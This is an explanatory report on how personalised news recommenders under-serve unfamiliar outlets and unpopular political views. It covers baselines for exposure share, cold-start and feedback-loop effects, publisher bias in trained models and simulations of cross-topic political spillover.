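# How personalised news feeds under-serve unfamiliar sources and unpopular views

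## What does it mean for a news feed to misrepresent a source or a view?

A personalised news feed is a list of news items that software, called a recommender, chooses and orders for one reader. News sites run such feeds on their own pages, aggregators such as Google News and Apple News build them from many publishers' output, and social platforms such as Facebook and X mix news with posts from friends and strangers. Recommenders influence what people read because far more news appears each day than anyone can read, and a story at the top of a phone screen is much more likely to be read than one forty places down. Publishers and political groups often complain that recommenders give them too little space. Judging such a complaint requires knowing something about how a feed is produced and deciding how much space would have been right.

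### From the pool to the screen

Most recommenders share a basic design. They start with a candidate pool, which is every item they could show at a given moment. On a newspaper's site the pool is the paper's own output, on an aggregator it comes from many publishers, and on a social platform anyone can add to it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the next two steps. Moderators and their software remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the pool, which can run to billions of items, to a shortlist of a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the reader.

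To rank the shortlist, the recommender needs a profile of the reader. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey of the field, *Personalized News Recommendation*, that few people rate the news they read, so the recommender has to infer their interests from clicks. In one common design, a neural network turns the text of each article into a list of numbers, and another turns the articles that the reader has clicked on into a list of the same length. The recommender multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, which is high when the article resembles what the reader clicked on before. It then sorts the shortlist by score and displays the top few, often after a last pass that breaks up runs of stories on one topic or from one outlet. The platform records what the reader does with these stories and updates the profile for the next feed. Clicks are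 poor evidence of interest, though. Wu and colleagues call them noisy, since a click doesn't always mean interest, and a story that was never displayed can't get any clicks.

Social platforms usually predict more than clicks. Engagement ranking orders items by predicted clicks, likes, replies or time spent, and X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show how it works there. Li and Gao (2026) reconstruct the 2023 version in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. For each request, the software gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A neural network estimated the probability that the user would like, repost or reply to each post, among other reactions. The software then multiplied each estimate by a fixed weight, such as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and added the results into one score.

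Take two invented posts. The first has a 20% chance of a like from this user, a 5% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. Weighting those chances gives 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.07, or about 0.22. The second has chances of 4%, 1% and 2%, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27, or 0.30, and ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5.0 for a reply. If the other two weights stay the same, the first post scores about 0.18 and the second 0.13, so the first now ranks higher even though the predicted behaviour hasn't changed. Li and Gao make a useful distinction between forecasting a reaction and deciding what it is worth, which is a judgement by the platform.

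Finding out whether a feed leans one way requires looking at what it shows, because published code does not settle the question. When X released its newer system in January 2026, it left out the training data and, at that point, the weights. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that any political tilt would now be in what the ranking model had learned from past likes, replies and reposts, which an outsider could not find by reading the code. Wiedemann also asserted that populist and right-wing accounts benefit most from this, but gave no measurements.

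### Under-serving, false news and the filter bubble

Exposure share is the part of a feed's visible space that goes to one source, tone or political position. Researchers often weight it by rank, because first place counts for more than twentieth. The baseline is the distribution they compare it with. A feed under-serves a source or a position when it gives it a smaller exposure share than the baseline does. Misrepresentation is a systematic gap between what a feed shows and its baseline, one that persists over many days or many readers.

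Whether a feed misrepresents a source or a view is a separate question from whether its stories are true. A feed that contains only accurate reports from one side still misrepresents the other side. A feed can also match its baseline to the percentage point and contain any number of false stories.

Misrepresentation also differs from the better-known filter bubble, an idea older than today's feeds. Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" for a newspaper made for a single reader. In *Being Digital* (1995), excerpted in Elon University's collection of past predictions, he imagined software that would read every newswire and newspaper, catch every broadcast and produce a summary "printed in an edition of one". He liked the prospect but did not think of it as all or nothing. Another passage in the collection describes a "Daily Us" for readers in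 the mood to browse, and a knob, like a volume control, for turning personalisation up or down.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalising software was closing people off from new ideas, and that many of them didn't know it. During the Egyptian uprising that year, Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the revolution, while another's had none. Later research casts doubt on the general claim. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Stray and colleagues, who consider the term vague, cite evidence that personalised news is no less diverse than what human editors select and that different users get quite similar news.

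That second finding weakens the case for filter bubbles, which are a condition of the reader, but not the case for under-serving, which happens to a source or a position. If an aggregator shows every reader the same dozen large outlets, no reader is in a private bubble, but every small outlet in the pool still gets no exposure.

### Unfamiliar sources and unpopular views

People who complain about feeds tend to treat unfamiliar sources and unpopular views as the same thing. An unfamiliar source is an outlet that a particular reader or most readers have rarely encountered. An unpopular view is a position that a particular reader or most people dislike. Either can occur without the other. A famous national newspaper can publish a column in favour of bringing back conscription in a country where hardly anyone wants it, and a website with two employees can report that the people of one county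 want to keep their hospital, which nobody disputes.

The recommender may rank both the newspaper's conscription column and the county website's story low, but it would do so based on different data. It has many clicks on the newspaper, and they may indicate that readers skip that sort of column. It has almost no clicks on the county website. More trial exposure for new outlets would therefore not help the column, and a rule to balance opinions about conscription would not help the website.

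Whether a view is unpopular also depends on whose opinion is being considered. A view that most of the country holds can be unpopular with one reader, whose feed may then leave it out, while a fringe view can fill the feed of someone who enjoys it. Source lean is the political position that researchers assign to a whole outlet, and viewpoint is the position that a single article takes or reports on a disputed question. A right-leaning paper also prints football results, court reports and occasional columns by socialists. Counting outlets is much easier than reading articles for their positions, so many figures about political balance in feeds measure source lean.

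### Short of what?

Suppose 2 of the 20 stories in a reader's feed, or 10%, come from right-leaning outlets. Suppose also that these outlets supply 25% of the candidate pool, make up 10% of the outlets the reader follows, and account for 35% of national news use.

| Baseline | Right-leaning share of baseline | Right-leaning share of feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 25% | 10% | 15 points short |
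| Outlets the reader follows | 10% | 10% | exactly fair |
| National news use | 35% | 10% | 25 points short |

Every row describes the same feed. A publisher who quotes the last row and a platform that quotes the middle one would both have the arithmetic right, so checking it would not settle their disagreement.

All three baselines have weaknesses. Comparing the feed with the candidate pool tests only the ranking. If an aggregator has signed up few right-leaning publishers, the feed can match the pool perfectly and still show few of their stories. An investigator who sees only the shortlist has a worse problem, because the rough filter may already have dropped the stories in question. The list of outlets a reader follows may not entirely reflect the reader's own choices, since an earlier feed may have suggested some of them. A six-month-old outlet accounts for almost none of national news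 use, so by that measure a feed that leaves it out altogether hardly under-serves it. National use may be a sensible yardstick for a view that millions hold but the reader dislikes, but it is close to useless for unfamiliar sources.

On social platforms, researchers can also compare a ranked feed with the chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first. The comparison shows the effect of ranking, but the chronological feed still reflects any imbalance in whom the reader follows.

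A single morning's feed is weak evidence of misrepresentation. If software filled the 20 places at random from a large pool that is 25% right-leaning, it would pick two or fewer right-leaning stories on about 9% of mornings. This is why the definition of misrepresentation includes the word "systematic".

Research on echo chambers, where people mostly hear their own side, has had similar trouble with measurement. Hartmann (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined why studies disagree about whether echo chambers exist and how the method of measurement and the setting affect the results.

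### What the news is for

The choice of baseline depends on what people want news to do, so it can't be made from data alone, however much there is. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) used democratic theory to distinguish four kinds of recommender: liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical, though she only sketched the last. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), including Helberger, then proposed ways to compute how far a feed meets the ideal behind each kind.

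On the liberal view, citizens know best what they need. They may spend the year reading about celebrities and watching cat videos as long as they know enough to vote, and no speaker has a right to an audience. Helberger accepts that a liberal recommender could give popular ideas more prominence, provided that nobody deliberately excludes an opinion. Vrijenhoek and colleagues would compare the recommended items with the reader's own reading history, which is similar to the middle row of the table. The invented feed passes by that standard. It could still fail a liberal test if, for instance, the software misread the reader's signals or its owner used it to manipulate the reader's political choices.

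A participatory democracy expects more of its citizens. They have to take part in public life, so they need to see the main political positions in their society, including those they would not have picked. It is less clear how much of each they should see. Helberger calls for proportional representation in a summary table, but the body of the article lists equality and tolerance among the participatory values "instead of proportionality". Vrijenhoek and colleagues choose proportionality and measure it by comparing the opinions in the recommendations with those in the pool. They take a perfect match to mean that the recommendations represent society, which is true only if the pool does. In the invented case, right-leaning outlets account for 25% of the pool and 35% of national use, so a feed could match the pool perfectly and still give them 10 percentage points less than their share of national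 use.

Deliberative theorists care about argument between opposed positions, and Helberger says explicitly that these should be represented equally rather than proportionally. If the rest of the pool divides into 45% left-leaning and 30% centrist outlets, equal treatment means a third each, and the feed is about 23 points short. Vrijenhoek and colleagues add that the balance has to hold across all recommendations together, not within every list. Most critics of filter bubbles come from this tradition, according to Helberger, yet personalisation also has the most to offer here, because a profile of what a reader already believes can be used to pick out arguments the reader has not met.

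On the critical view, a feed should favour people whom the powerful ignore. Vrijenhoek and colleagues apply this view by inverting the distribution of opinions in the pool. They do not specify how, but one simple method, weighting each group by one divided by its share, would give right-leaning outlets about 42% of the feed. The invented feed falls 32 points short of that. The calculation is correct but probably irrelevant, since outlets with more than a third of national news use are hardly marginal. Partly for such reasons, the team proposes a separate measure of who is speaking, based on how often articles mention people from minority groups. They admit that this measure is flawed, because a mention may be hostile.

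Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard", and Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to media companies and their missions. That seems reasonable for a newspaper with a known editorial line. It is less satisfactory for a large platform accused of misrepresentation, which could wait for the results and then adopt whichever baseline its feed meets. Its accusers could likewise pick a baseline the feed fails. Either side is more believable if it commits to a baseline before it measures the feed.

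### The trouble with left and right

The worked example sorts outlets by left and right, as does much of the research. Møller Hartley and Petrucci object to this habit in *Diversifying for Democracy* (2024). They searched two databases for papers on diversity in news recommenders published between 2011 and August 2024, kept 57 of the 65 results, and coded each paper by the problem diversity was meant to solve. Up to about 2018, computer scientists mostly worried that readers would get bored with more of the same. After that the main concern became democracy, but most papers still reduced diversity to a spread of topics or to political positions on a left-right scale, usually within a single news site.

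The sample is small, as the authors concede, and they mostly give examples of the pattern rather than count how often it occurs. Their search also required the word "diversity", so it could have missed work on viewpoints or fairness that used other terms. But the omissions they list are hard to dismiss. A left-right scale is of little use for describing disputes such as the one over abortion unless the positions happen to line up with left and right. It can't be used to detect that coverage across the spectrum keeps portraying immigrants as criminals or women as emotional. It also leaves out lifestyle and service journalism, where people argue about how to live. Most readers use several news sites, so someone who gets politics from one and sport from another may have a varied news diet that can't be measured by studying a single site.

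Møller Hartley and Petrucci attribute the narrowness mostly to what software can detect. They mention one exception, a paper that separately records how strongly an article supports or opposes a proposal and the kind of reasoning behind that stance. Better detection would help with articles already in the data, but not with people whose views no outlet in the pool reports. A feed can leave those views out completely even when it matches its candidate pool exactly.

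## How does ranking push unfamiliar sources out of sight?

An outlet that gets into the candidate pool can still lose most of its exposure at the ranking stage, even if nobody at the platform wants to suppress it. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) defines popularity bias as the tendency of recommenders to "disproportionately surface already well-known items". In news, this bias has several ordinary causes that reinforce one another.

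### Familiar names

Someone choosing between two headlines about the same budget vote may well pick the one from a paper they have heard of, but this is harder to demonstrate than one might expect. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed a mobile news app's logs from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. Park scored how evenly each user's recommendations and clicks were spread across publishers, from 0 for a single publisher to 1 for an even spread. On average, clicks scored 0.27 lower than recommendations, which makes it look as though readers were narrowing their choices to a few favourite publishers.

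However, a person who clicks on three stories can't click on more than three publishers. When Park randomly cut each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks, the publisher gap was no longer robust. Clicks were also concentrated when Park pooled all the users, but 65% of those clicks came through the app's headline sections, so the concentration may partly reflect which stories appeared there.

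### No clicks to learn from

A recommender that learns from clicks has trouble with stories nobody has clicked on yet. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it is severe in news because stories go stale quickly. Raza and Ding (2021) explain in *News Recommender System* that a news item lasts minutes, hours or a few days, so it may no longer be worth recommending by the time the software has collected enough reading histories to recommend it.

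Google News's 2007 system recommended stories partly based on what similar readers had clicked on. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system was too slow to pick up new stories and often recommended entertainment news to people who had never read any.

Comparing the text of articles helps, because software can match a story to a reader's interests before anyone has clicked on it. But many rankings also depend on past clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe the formula that the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten used for most of its front page. Half of an article's score came from its recent clicks and a quarter from its click rate on the front page. The rest depended on how new it was and how important the journalists thought it was. When the paper later added a personalised score, it trained the model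 only on articles with at least 100 clicks in the previous 21 days. Such a threshold excludes a newspaper's obscure articles from the training data, and on an aggregator it could exclude most of a small outlet's output.

A new outlet's stories must be displayed many times before a platform can reliably estimate how often readers click on them. Suppose readers would click on 4% of the stories if they saw them. There is a 13% chance that the first 50 displays produce no clicks, and a recommender that then stopped showing the outlet would never collect the data to correct its error. To have an 80% chance of telling a 4% click rate from a 6% one, using the usual 5% significance test, the platform would have to display each outlet's stories about 1,900 times. A national newspaper may get that many displays in minutes, but a county news site may not get them in a month.

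### What models learn about publishers

Recommenders can also learn which publishers tend to attract clicks. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2022) examined this in *ProFairRec*, using six weeks of data from a million Microsoft News users in late 2019, covering 130,379 articles from 1,705 publishers. They ranked the publishers by average clicks per article, divided them into a more-clicked and a less-clicked half, and trained five existing recommenders on the data. Depending on the recommender, an article from the less-clicked half was only 12% to 16% as likely to reach a reader's top ten as one from the more-clicked half.

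The original dataset did not include publishers' names, so the team had to collect them separately. The recommenders must therefore have learned the pattern from other clues, such as the subjects and wording of the stories.

To find out how much of the gap they could remove, the researchers added a second component to each recommender during training. This component received only the publisher's identity, so it could account for clicks that depended on who had published a story. Another network tried to predict the publisher from the original component's summary of the text, and the training penalised the original component when the prediction was right. The researchers then ranked stories without the publisher component. In one recommender, NRMS, the less-clicked half's relative chance of reaching the top ten rose from 12% to 36%. Accuracy, measured as the probability of scoring a clicked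 story above an unclicked one, fell slightly from 68.1% to 67.6%.

This is good evidence that signals tied to publishers account for part of the gap. The rest is harder to interpret because the less-clicked publishers may have covered subjects that fewer people cared about. Microsoft News had also displayed some publishers' stories far more often than others', which would raise their click counts regardless of what readers thought of the stories.

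Language models that select news also seem to prefer some sources over others. In one task in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models chose articles from the news aggregator AllSides, and swapping the source labels noticeably changed the mix of stories they selected. Instructions to avoid bias had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist material. Smaller models had weaker source preferences. Swapping labels isolates the effect of a source's name better than click data can, but it tests associations already in the language model, not what a feed learns from its readers.

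### The feedback loop

A story's position affects its clicks regardless of its merits. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) model this by multiplying an item's appeal to a user by 1/n^0.8, where n is its rank, a formula they chose to approximate the observed effect of rank on clicks. Under this formula, an item ranked tenth has about 16% of the appeal it would have if ranked first. The platform then uses the resulting clicks as evidence of what people want, even though its own ranking helped produce them.

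In a hypothetical example, two outlets are equally good, but only one has a familiar name. Readers click on 6% of the stories they see from the familiar outlet and 4% of those from the other. The recommender splits the first 1,000 displays equally, then divides each later 1,000 in proportion to the clicks in the round before. In the first round, the familiar outlet gets 30 clicks and the other gets 20. The familiar outlet has 60% of the clicks, so it gets 600 displays in the second round. Those produce 36 clicks, against 16 for the other outlet, which raises the familiar outlet's share of clicks to 69%.

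| Round | Familiar outlet's exposure if all of it follows clicks | Familiar outlet's exposure if 20% goes to exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 69% | 64% |
| 3 | 77% | 68% |
| 4 | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% |

Readers' preferences stay the same throughout. The familiar outlet pulls ahead because each round multiplies the ratio of its exposure to its rival's by 1.5, and after ten rounds it has 98% of the exposure.

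Exploration means showing items to learn about them rather than because they already score well. In the last column, the recommender reserves a fifth of the slots for exploration and divides them equally between the outlets. The familiar outlet still gains, but its share levels off at about 76%. With only a tenth of the slots reserved, it levels off at about 87%. Exploration therefore keeps the less familiar outlet in view, but with less than the 40% share it would get if exposure were proportional to click rates.

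The recommender could avoid the runaway growth by dividing each outlet's clicks by its displays. It would then calculate 6% and 4% every time, and the split would stay at 60 to 40. But this requires reliable estimates of both rates, and a recommender doesn't have one for a new outlet.

One remedy, which Wu and colleagues cover in their survey of news recommendation, is to rank items by an upper estimate of their click rate, which is the expected rate plus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose the margin is two standard errors. A familiar outlet with a 6% click rate over 10,000 displays gets an upper estimate of 6.5%. A newcomer with 4% over 100 displays gets 7.9%, so it ranks first. If its rate is still 4% after 1,000 displays, its upper estimate falls to 5.2% and the familiar outlet overtakes it. The method gives newcomers enough displays to test their appeal, but it doesn't keep them ranked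 high if few readers click. An outlet that readers avoid only because they don't recognise its name will therefore probably still drop down the ranking.

### Does the loop run like this in practice?

Chaney and colleagues tested the loop in simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items at each step. They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on each user's true preferences. After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When the software retrained at every step on behaviour it had already influenced, all four recommenders made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them. The users served worst tended to be those whose choices had converged the most.

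Matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in many users' behaviour, spread consumption less evenly across items than matching items by their content did, though both methods made users alike to a similar degree. An obscure publisher would presumably do better under content matching.

More recent simulations disagree about whether recommenders narrow what each person consumes. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models online shopping, the feedback loop broadened what each person bought but generally concentrated total purchases on fewer items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that the variety in each person's consumption fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested, as long as users followed recommendations at a constant rate. The shopping result suggests that news readers could each see a wider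 range of outlets while small outlets' share of total readership shrank. But Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) caution in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not match real behaviour.

In an experiment at the newspaper Aftenposten, however, personalisation spread article displays more evenly across sections. For 34 days from the end of November 2023, the newspaper randomly divided about 58,000 subscribers between its existing ranking and one in which a personalised score counted for 20%. Holzleitner and colleagues measured how unequally displays were distributed across sections, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality, and the figure fell from 0.650 to 0.615 with personalisation. They also report a weaker bias towards popular articles, but one of their measures, displays per distinct article,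 is hard to interpret because readers in the personalised group scrolled less and so saw fewer articles in total. The more even spread across sections is better evidence.

The result makes sense because Aftenposten had been ranking stories mostly by popularity, which sends everyone to the same stories, and a modest personal score moves some readers elsewhere. Editors also controlled the pool of stories and placed the top four by hand. Since every article came from Aftenposten, the experiment did not test whether personalisation would help a small outlet competing with large ones.

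### Who comes top in search

Researchers can also measure concentration in search results collected by real people. For *More of the Same?*, Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023) recruited 1,598 people across the United States in May 2019. Each participant searched for one of four terms ("immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime") on Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The researchers asked participants to sign in, so that the platforms could personalise the results, and to submit the top three links. Participants submitted 28,475 valid links.

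Liberals, moderates and conservatives saw much the same sources. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose top three results included the named source. These are percentages of people, not of exposures, so several sources can reach 90% at once.

| Platform and search term | Source | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, "immigration" | New York Times | 93.8% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
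| Google News, "crime" | Fox News | 93.7% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| YouTube, "state Republicans" | Guardian News | 98.9% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Facebook, "crime" | True Crime Daily | 90.1% | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| Twitter, "crime" | Los Angeles Times | 70.1% | 76.2% | 73.8% |

Results also varied little by region, except that Google's ordinary search results for "state Republicans" directed people to their own state's party. National news organisations dominated, and local outlets rarely appeared near the top. There were exceptions, such as the Dallas Morning News, which reached about 87% of liberals and moderates and 91% of conservatives in the news stories that Google suggested for "immigration". Google is unlikely to have been tailoring those suggestions to local readers, since the participants lived all over the country.

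The audit is strong evidence against personal bubbles in these searches, but weaker evidence of under-serving. Nechushtai and colleagues did not compare the results with the candidate pool, so their figures can't show how many suitable local stories were left out. All searches for a given term took place on the same afternoon, when a few big stories could easily fill all three places. Broad terms such as "crime" also provide little basis for selecting a local paper. Unlike a feed, a search also starts with a user's request.

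Still, the finding fits earlier work. Nechushtai and colleagues cite several studies that found uniform results favouring major national outlets over small and local ones, including a 2018 study of Google News in Germany by Haim, Graefe and Brosius, which used simulated users. The favoured outlets do change, however. Fox News hardly appeared in a similar audit of Google News in 2016, but by 2019 it was among the three most prominent news organisations across the platforms.

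Fame outside a platform doesn't guarantee prominence on it either. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 12,000 automated sessions on the French news section of YouTube between January and April 2022. Each session began with no viewing history, picked a random video from the section and followed autoplay through four more. Creators native to YouTube did better than the established press and radio, while television channels kept some advantage. The researchers suggest that formats made for video attract more engagement. They didn't compare what YouTube displayed with everything available, so some of the imbalance could come from how much each kind of source uploaded.

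### Do obscure outlets deserve less room?

The main objection to giving small outlets more exposure is that many may be obscure for good reason. A large newsroom has editors, lawyers and a reputation to lose, while anybody can set up a website and call it news. If popularity were a reasonable guide to reliability, the feedback loop would help readers by favouring reliable sources.

Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*. They combined the web traffic of 6,890 Americans with reliability scores for 3,765 news sources from NewsGuard, a company whose trained reviewers assess journalistic standards. A site's reliability had a correlation of 0.03 with its number of visitors and 0.05 with its page views, neither significantly different from zero. Among sites with mostly Republican visitors, the correlation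 with visitor numbers was −0.12, which was also not significant.

A recommender that uses popularity as a stand-in for reliability is therefore using a measure that contains almost no information about it. The same result means that small sites are no more reliable than large ones on average. Some obscure outlets deserve little exposure, but traffic figures can't be used to identify them. The smallest and newest outlets may also be missing from the data, since a site was counted only if it had visitors from the panel and a NewsGuard review.

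Bhadani and colleagues propose a different signal, the political diversity of a site's audience. They placed visitors on a seven-point scale of party identification and calculated the variance for each site. After they adjusted for the audience's average position, the correlation between this variance and reliability was 0.38. That is far stronger than the correlation for popularity, though it leaves most of the variation in reliability unexplained. The relationship was much stronger among sites with mostly Republican visitors than among those with mostly Democratic ones.

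The researchers then built a recommender that predicted which sites a person would visit from the habits of similar people. Its top choices were less trustworthy than those of a simple popularity ranking or the sites people actually visited most. Adding audience diversity made the recommendations more trustworthy than all three, with a small loss of accuracy.

This would not necessarily help an unfamiliar source. The test only re-ranked sites each person had already visited, so it could not show what happens when a feed introduces a new one. The signal also has a cold-start problem, since the variance among six visitors means very little. A local news site in a county where nearly everyone votes the same way would have a politically uniform audience, so the recommender would rank it lower however good its reporting was.

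## How does a recommender learn to hide political positions a reader dislikes?

A recommender can learn a reader's politics even if its data include no field for party or ideology. Readers' opinions influence many of their clicks on political news, so any pattern in the data that correlates with those opinions can affect the ranking.

### Politics without a politics field

A recommender can learn to distinguish political positions by the wording of articles. In *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021) found that right-leaning American articles on immigration were much more likely to contain words such as "illegal" and "alien", while "undocumented" was more common in left-leaning ones. A recommender that compares the text of articles can use these words to predict which stories a reader will click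 on and which they will skip, even if no label marks the words as political.

Collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar click histories have liked, can pick up politics without processing the text. If people who click on stories about gun rights also tend to click on stories about tax cuts, the software will recommend tax-cut stories to the next gun-rights reader. In *Cross-Cutting Political Awareness through Diverse News Recommendations*, Paudel and Bernstein (2019) estimated the political positions of users and individual stories from behaviour such as sharing on social media. They made separate estimates for each political event because general labels can mislead. In the Brexit referendum, a selection of Conservative and Labour politicians could look balanced even if all of them supported the same campaign. Paudel and Bernstein wanted to show people more varied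 views, but a recommender built only to get clicks could use the same behaviour to show people a narrower range of views.

A recommender can also learn from which outlet published a story. If a reader always skips one newspaper, the software may rank all its stories low, including its football reports. The Microsoft News experiment by Wu, Qi and colleagues suggests that removing the newspaper's name would not necessarily help.

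Once a recommender has learned a reader's political lean, sorting articles by predicted clicks can remove opposing views completely, even if the reader's preference is only moderate. Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Political Coordinates*, describe a simulated liberal who might click on 94% of very liberal articles about abortion, 80% of moderately liberal ones, 65% of neutral ones, 21% of moderately conservative ones and 10% of very conservative ones. If a feed showed equal numbers of each, 40% of the articles shown and about 11% of those clicked would be conservative. A recommender that estimated the probabilities correctly and sorted by them would fill every slot with very liberal articles, as long as the pool held enough of them. The reader would see no conservative articles, and no neutral ones either, even though they would have clicked on about two-thirds of the neutral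 ones. Real feeds are less uniform, because the estimates are noisy and many recommenders deliberately mix in other stories.

### How clicks on one topic affect another

A recommender can also be wrong about what a reader dislikes. For example, a reader might prefer left-leaning coverage of taxes and right-leaning coverage of crime, but have clicked on hundreds of tax stories and only a few crime stories. The recommender assigns a weight to each word, adds up the weights in an article and converts the total into a click probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total).

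The recommender has learned two weights from the tax stories: +1.2 for "right-wing", which left-leaning outlets use about their opponents, and −1.2 for "radical left". It has learned two more from the few crime stories: +0.3 for "soft-on-crime" and −0.3 for "over-policing". Two new crime stories arrive. The left-leaning one contains "right-wing" and "over-policing", so it scores +0.9, which gives a predicted click probability of 71%. The right-leaning one contains "radical left" and "soft-on-crime", so it scores −0.9, which gives 29%. The recommender puts the left-leaning story first, although this reader would prefer the other.

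More clicks on crime stories could correct the mistake. If they changed the two crime-specific weights to +1.5 and −1.5, the probabilities would be 43% for the left-leaning story and 57% for the right-leaning one. But the reader has to see right-leaning crime stories to click on them, and the recommender ranks them low.

### Which readers fare worst?

Liu and colleagues looked for such errors in a simulation. They collected more than 900,000 articles from 41 American outlets between September 2019 and August 2020, and rated each article from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) according to its outlet. From these they drew 40,000 political articles on 14 topics, with 8,000 at each rating. They created 100 artificial readers for each of nine political types the Pew Research Center had identified in surveys. Each recommender started with a reader's responses to 700 articles, then recommended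 1,000 more, one at a time.

The researchers compared the results with those of an "oracle", an idealised recommender with direct access to each reader's true preferences. They set the oracle to achieve a similar click rate, so that any remaining difference in what the two showed would reflect the ordinary recommender's errors. Nobody can make this comparison with real readers, because their true preferences are unknown.

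Readers with strong, consistent views got the least varied feeds and clicked the most. For example, "Country first conservatives" clicked on over 60% of their recommendations, which had an average rating of nearly +1. The recommender that compared article texts showed them 113 more very conservative immigration articles than the oracle did, probably because partisan wording on that topic is easy to learn. Collaborative filtering showed them too few such articles because it grouped them with other conservatives who had milder views on immigration.

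Readers of the type Pew calls "devout and diverse" lean right on most issues but left on race, welfare and health care. Both kinds of recommender showed them too few left-leaning articles on those three subjects. Collaborative filtering treated them like other right-leaning readers. The text-based recommender erred because articles on different subjects share vocabulary. The word "baby" is associated with right-leaning articles on both abortion and health care, so clicks on conservative abortion stories led to recommendations of conservative health-care stories. "Socialist" had a similar effect across taxes and welfare.

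Which readers lose most therefore depends on whether their feeds are compared with the candidate pool or with their own preferences. Strong partisans' feeds differ most from the pool, but they contain much of what those readers want. Readers with mixed views lose most when feeds are compared with preferences. Publishers lose too, because a left-leaning article about welfare doesn't reach "devout and diverse" readers who would have liked it. According to Earl and colleagues, readers of this type made up about 8% of the American public in Pew's data.

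A more accurate recommender would help readers with mixed views, but it wouldn't make partisans' feeds more balanced. When Liu and colleagues optimised the oracle for higher click rates, it achieved them with even more extreme and uniform recommendations.

The main weakness of the simulation is that it gives every article its outlet's rating, so the text-based recommender may partly have learned outlets' house styles rather than their articles' positions. Measuring outlets instead of articles can change a study's result considerably. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a blog post about research on Facebook, points out that ranking appeared to increase political segregation when researchers compared whole sites, but made no difference when they compared individual links.

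### How much does the spillover cost?

Shivaram, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured more directly how reading on one topic affects recommendations on another in *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation*. They took 100,000 of the articles, grouped them by subject using software, and drew 45 pairs of topics. For each pair, they simulated a reader who wanted liberal articles on one topic and conservative articles on the other. They trained the recommender on a history in which 90% of the articles were on the first topic, then tested it on equal numbers from both.

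Shivaram (2023), a dissertation that includes this work, gives the average accuracy of each recommender. Each topic had as many liberal as conservative articles, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Recommender | Accuracy on the main topic | Accuracy on the minor topic |
|---|---|---|
| UNBERT, an existing news recommender | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| Standard attention network | 68.2% | 49.8% |
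| Attention network with two corrections | 68.7% | 55.2% |
| Separate model for each topic | 70.1% | 59.6% |

The standard network did no better than guessing on the minor topic. UNBERT did worse than guessing, which suggests that it was applying the reader's politics from the main topic. A separate model for each topic, trained on the same few examples, reached 59.6%, so mixing the topics lowered the standard network's score by about 10 percentage points. Scarce data must account for much of the remaining difference between the topics.

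The two corrections recovered just over half of those 10 points. One made the network give less attention to 200 terms that indicate an outlet's politics on almost any subject, such as "socialist" and "right-wing". The other trained the network to identify a word that the researchers had removed from the headline, which encouraged it to focus on what each story was about.

The test was deliberately severe, since few people hold exactly opposite politics on two subjects and read nine times as much about one of them. Hiding partisan language from a recommender may also fail to produce a balanced feed because, as Earl and colleagues point out, outlets on one side may supply most of the coverage of a topic. A recommender without information about political lean could then show mostly that side's articles and couldn't correct the imbalance. Earl and colleagues prefer to estimate a reader's position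 on each topic and use it to find articles with a different slant, though they too have tested their method on simulated readers.

### Does it get worse over time?

Liu and colleagues kept their readers' opinions fixed and studied only short-term effects. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023) describes a longer simulation using a version of the same data, with 500 readers of five political types and 40,000 rounds of five recommendations each. The recommender retrained every 200 rounds. Even with fixed opinions, readers clicked on increasingly extreme articles, except for the "bystanders", who had mild views. Sorting by predicted clicks should produce this pattern as the predictions improve.

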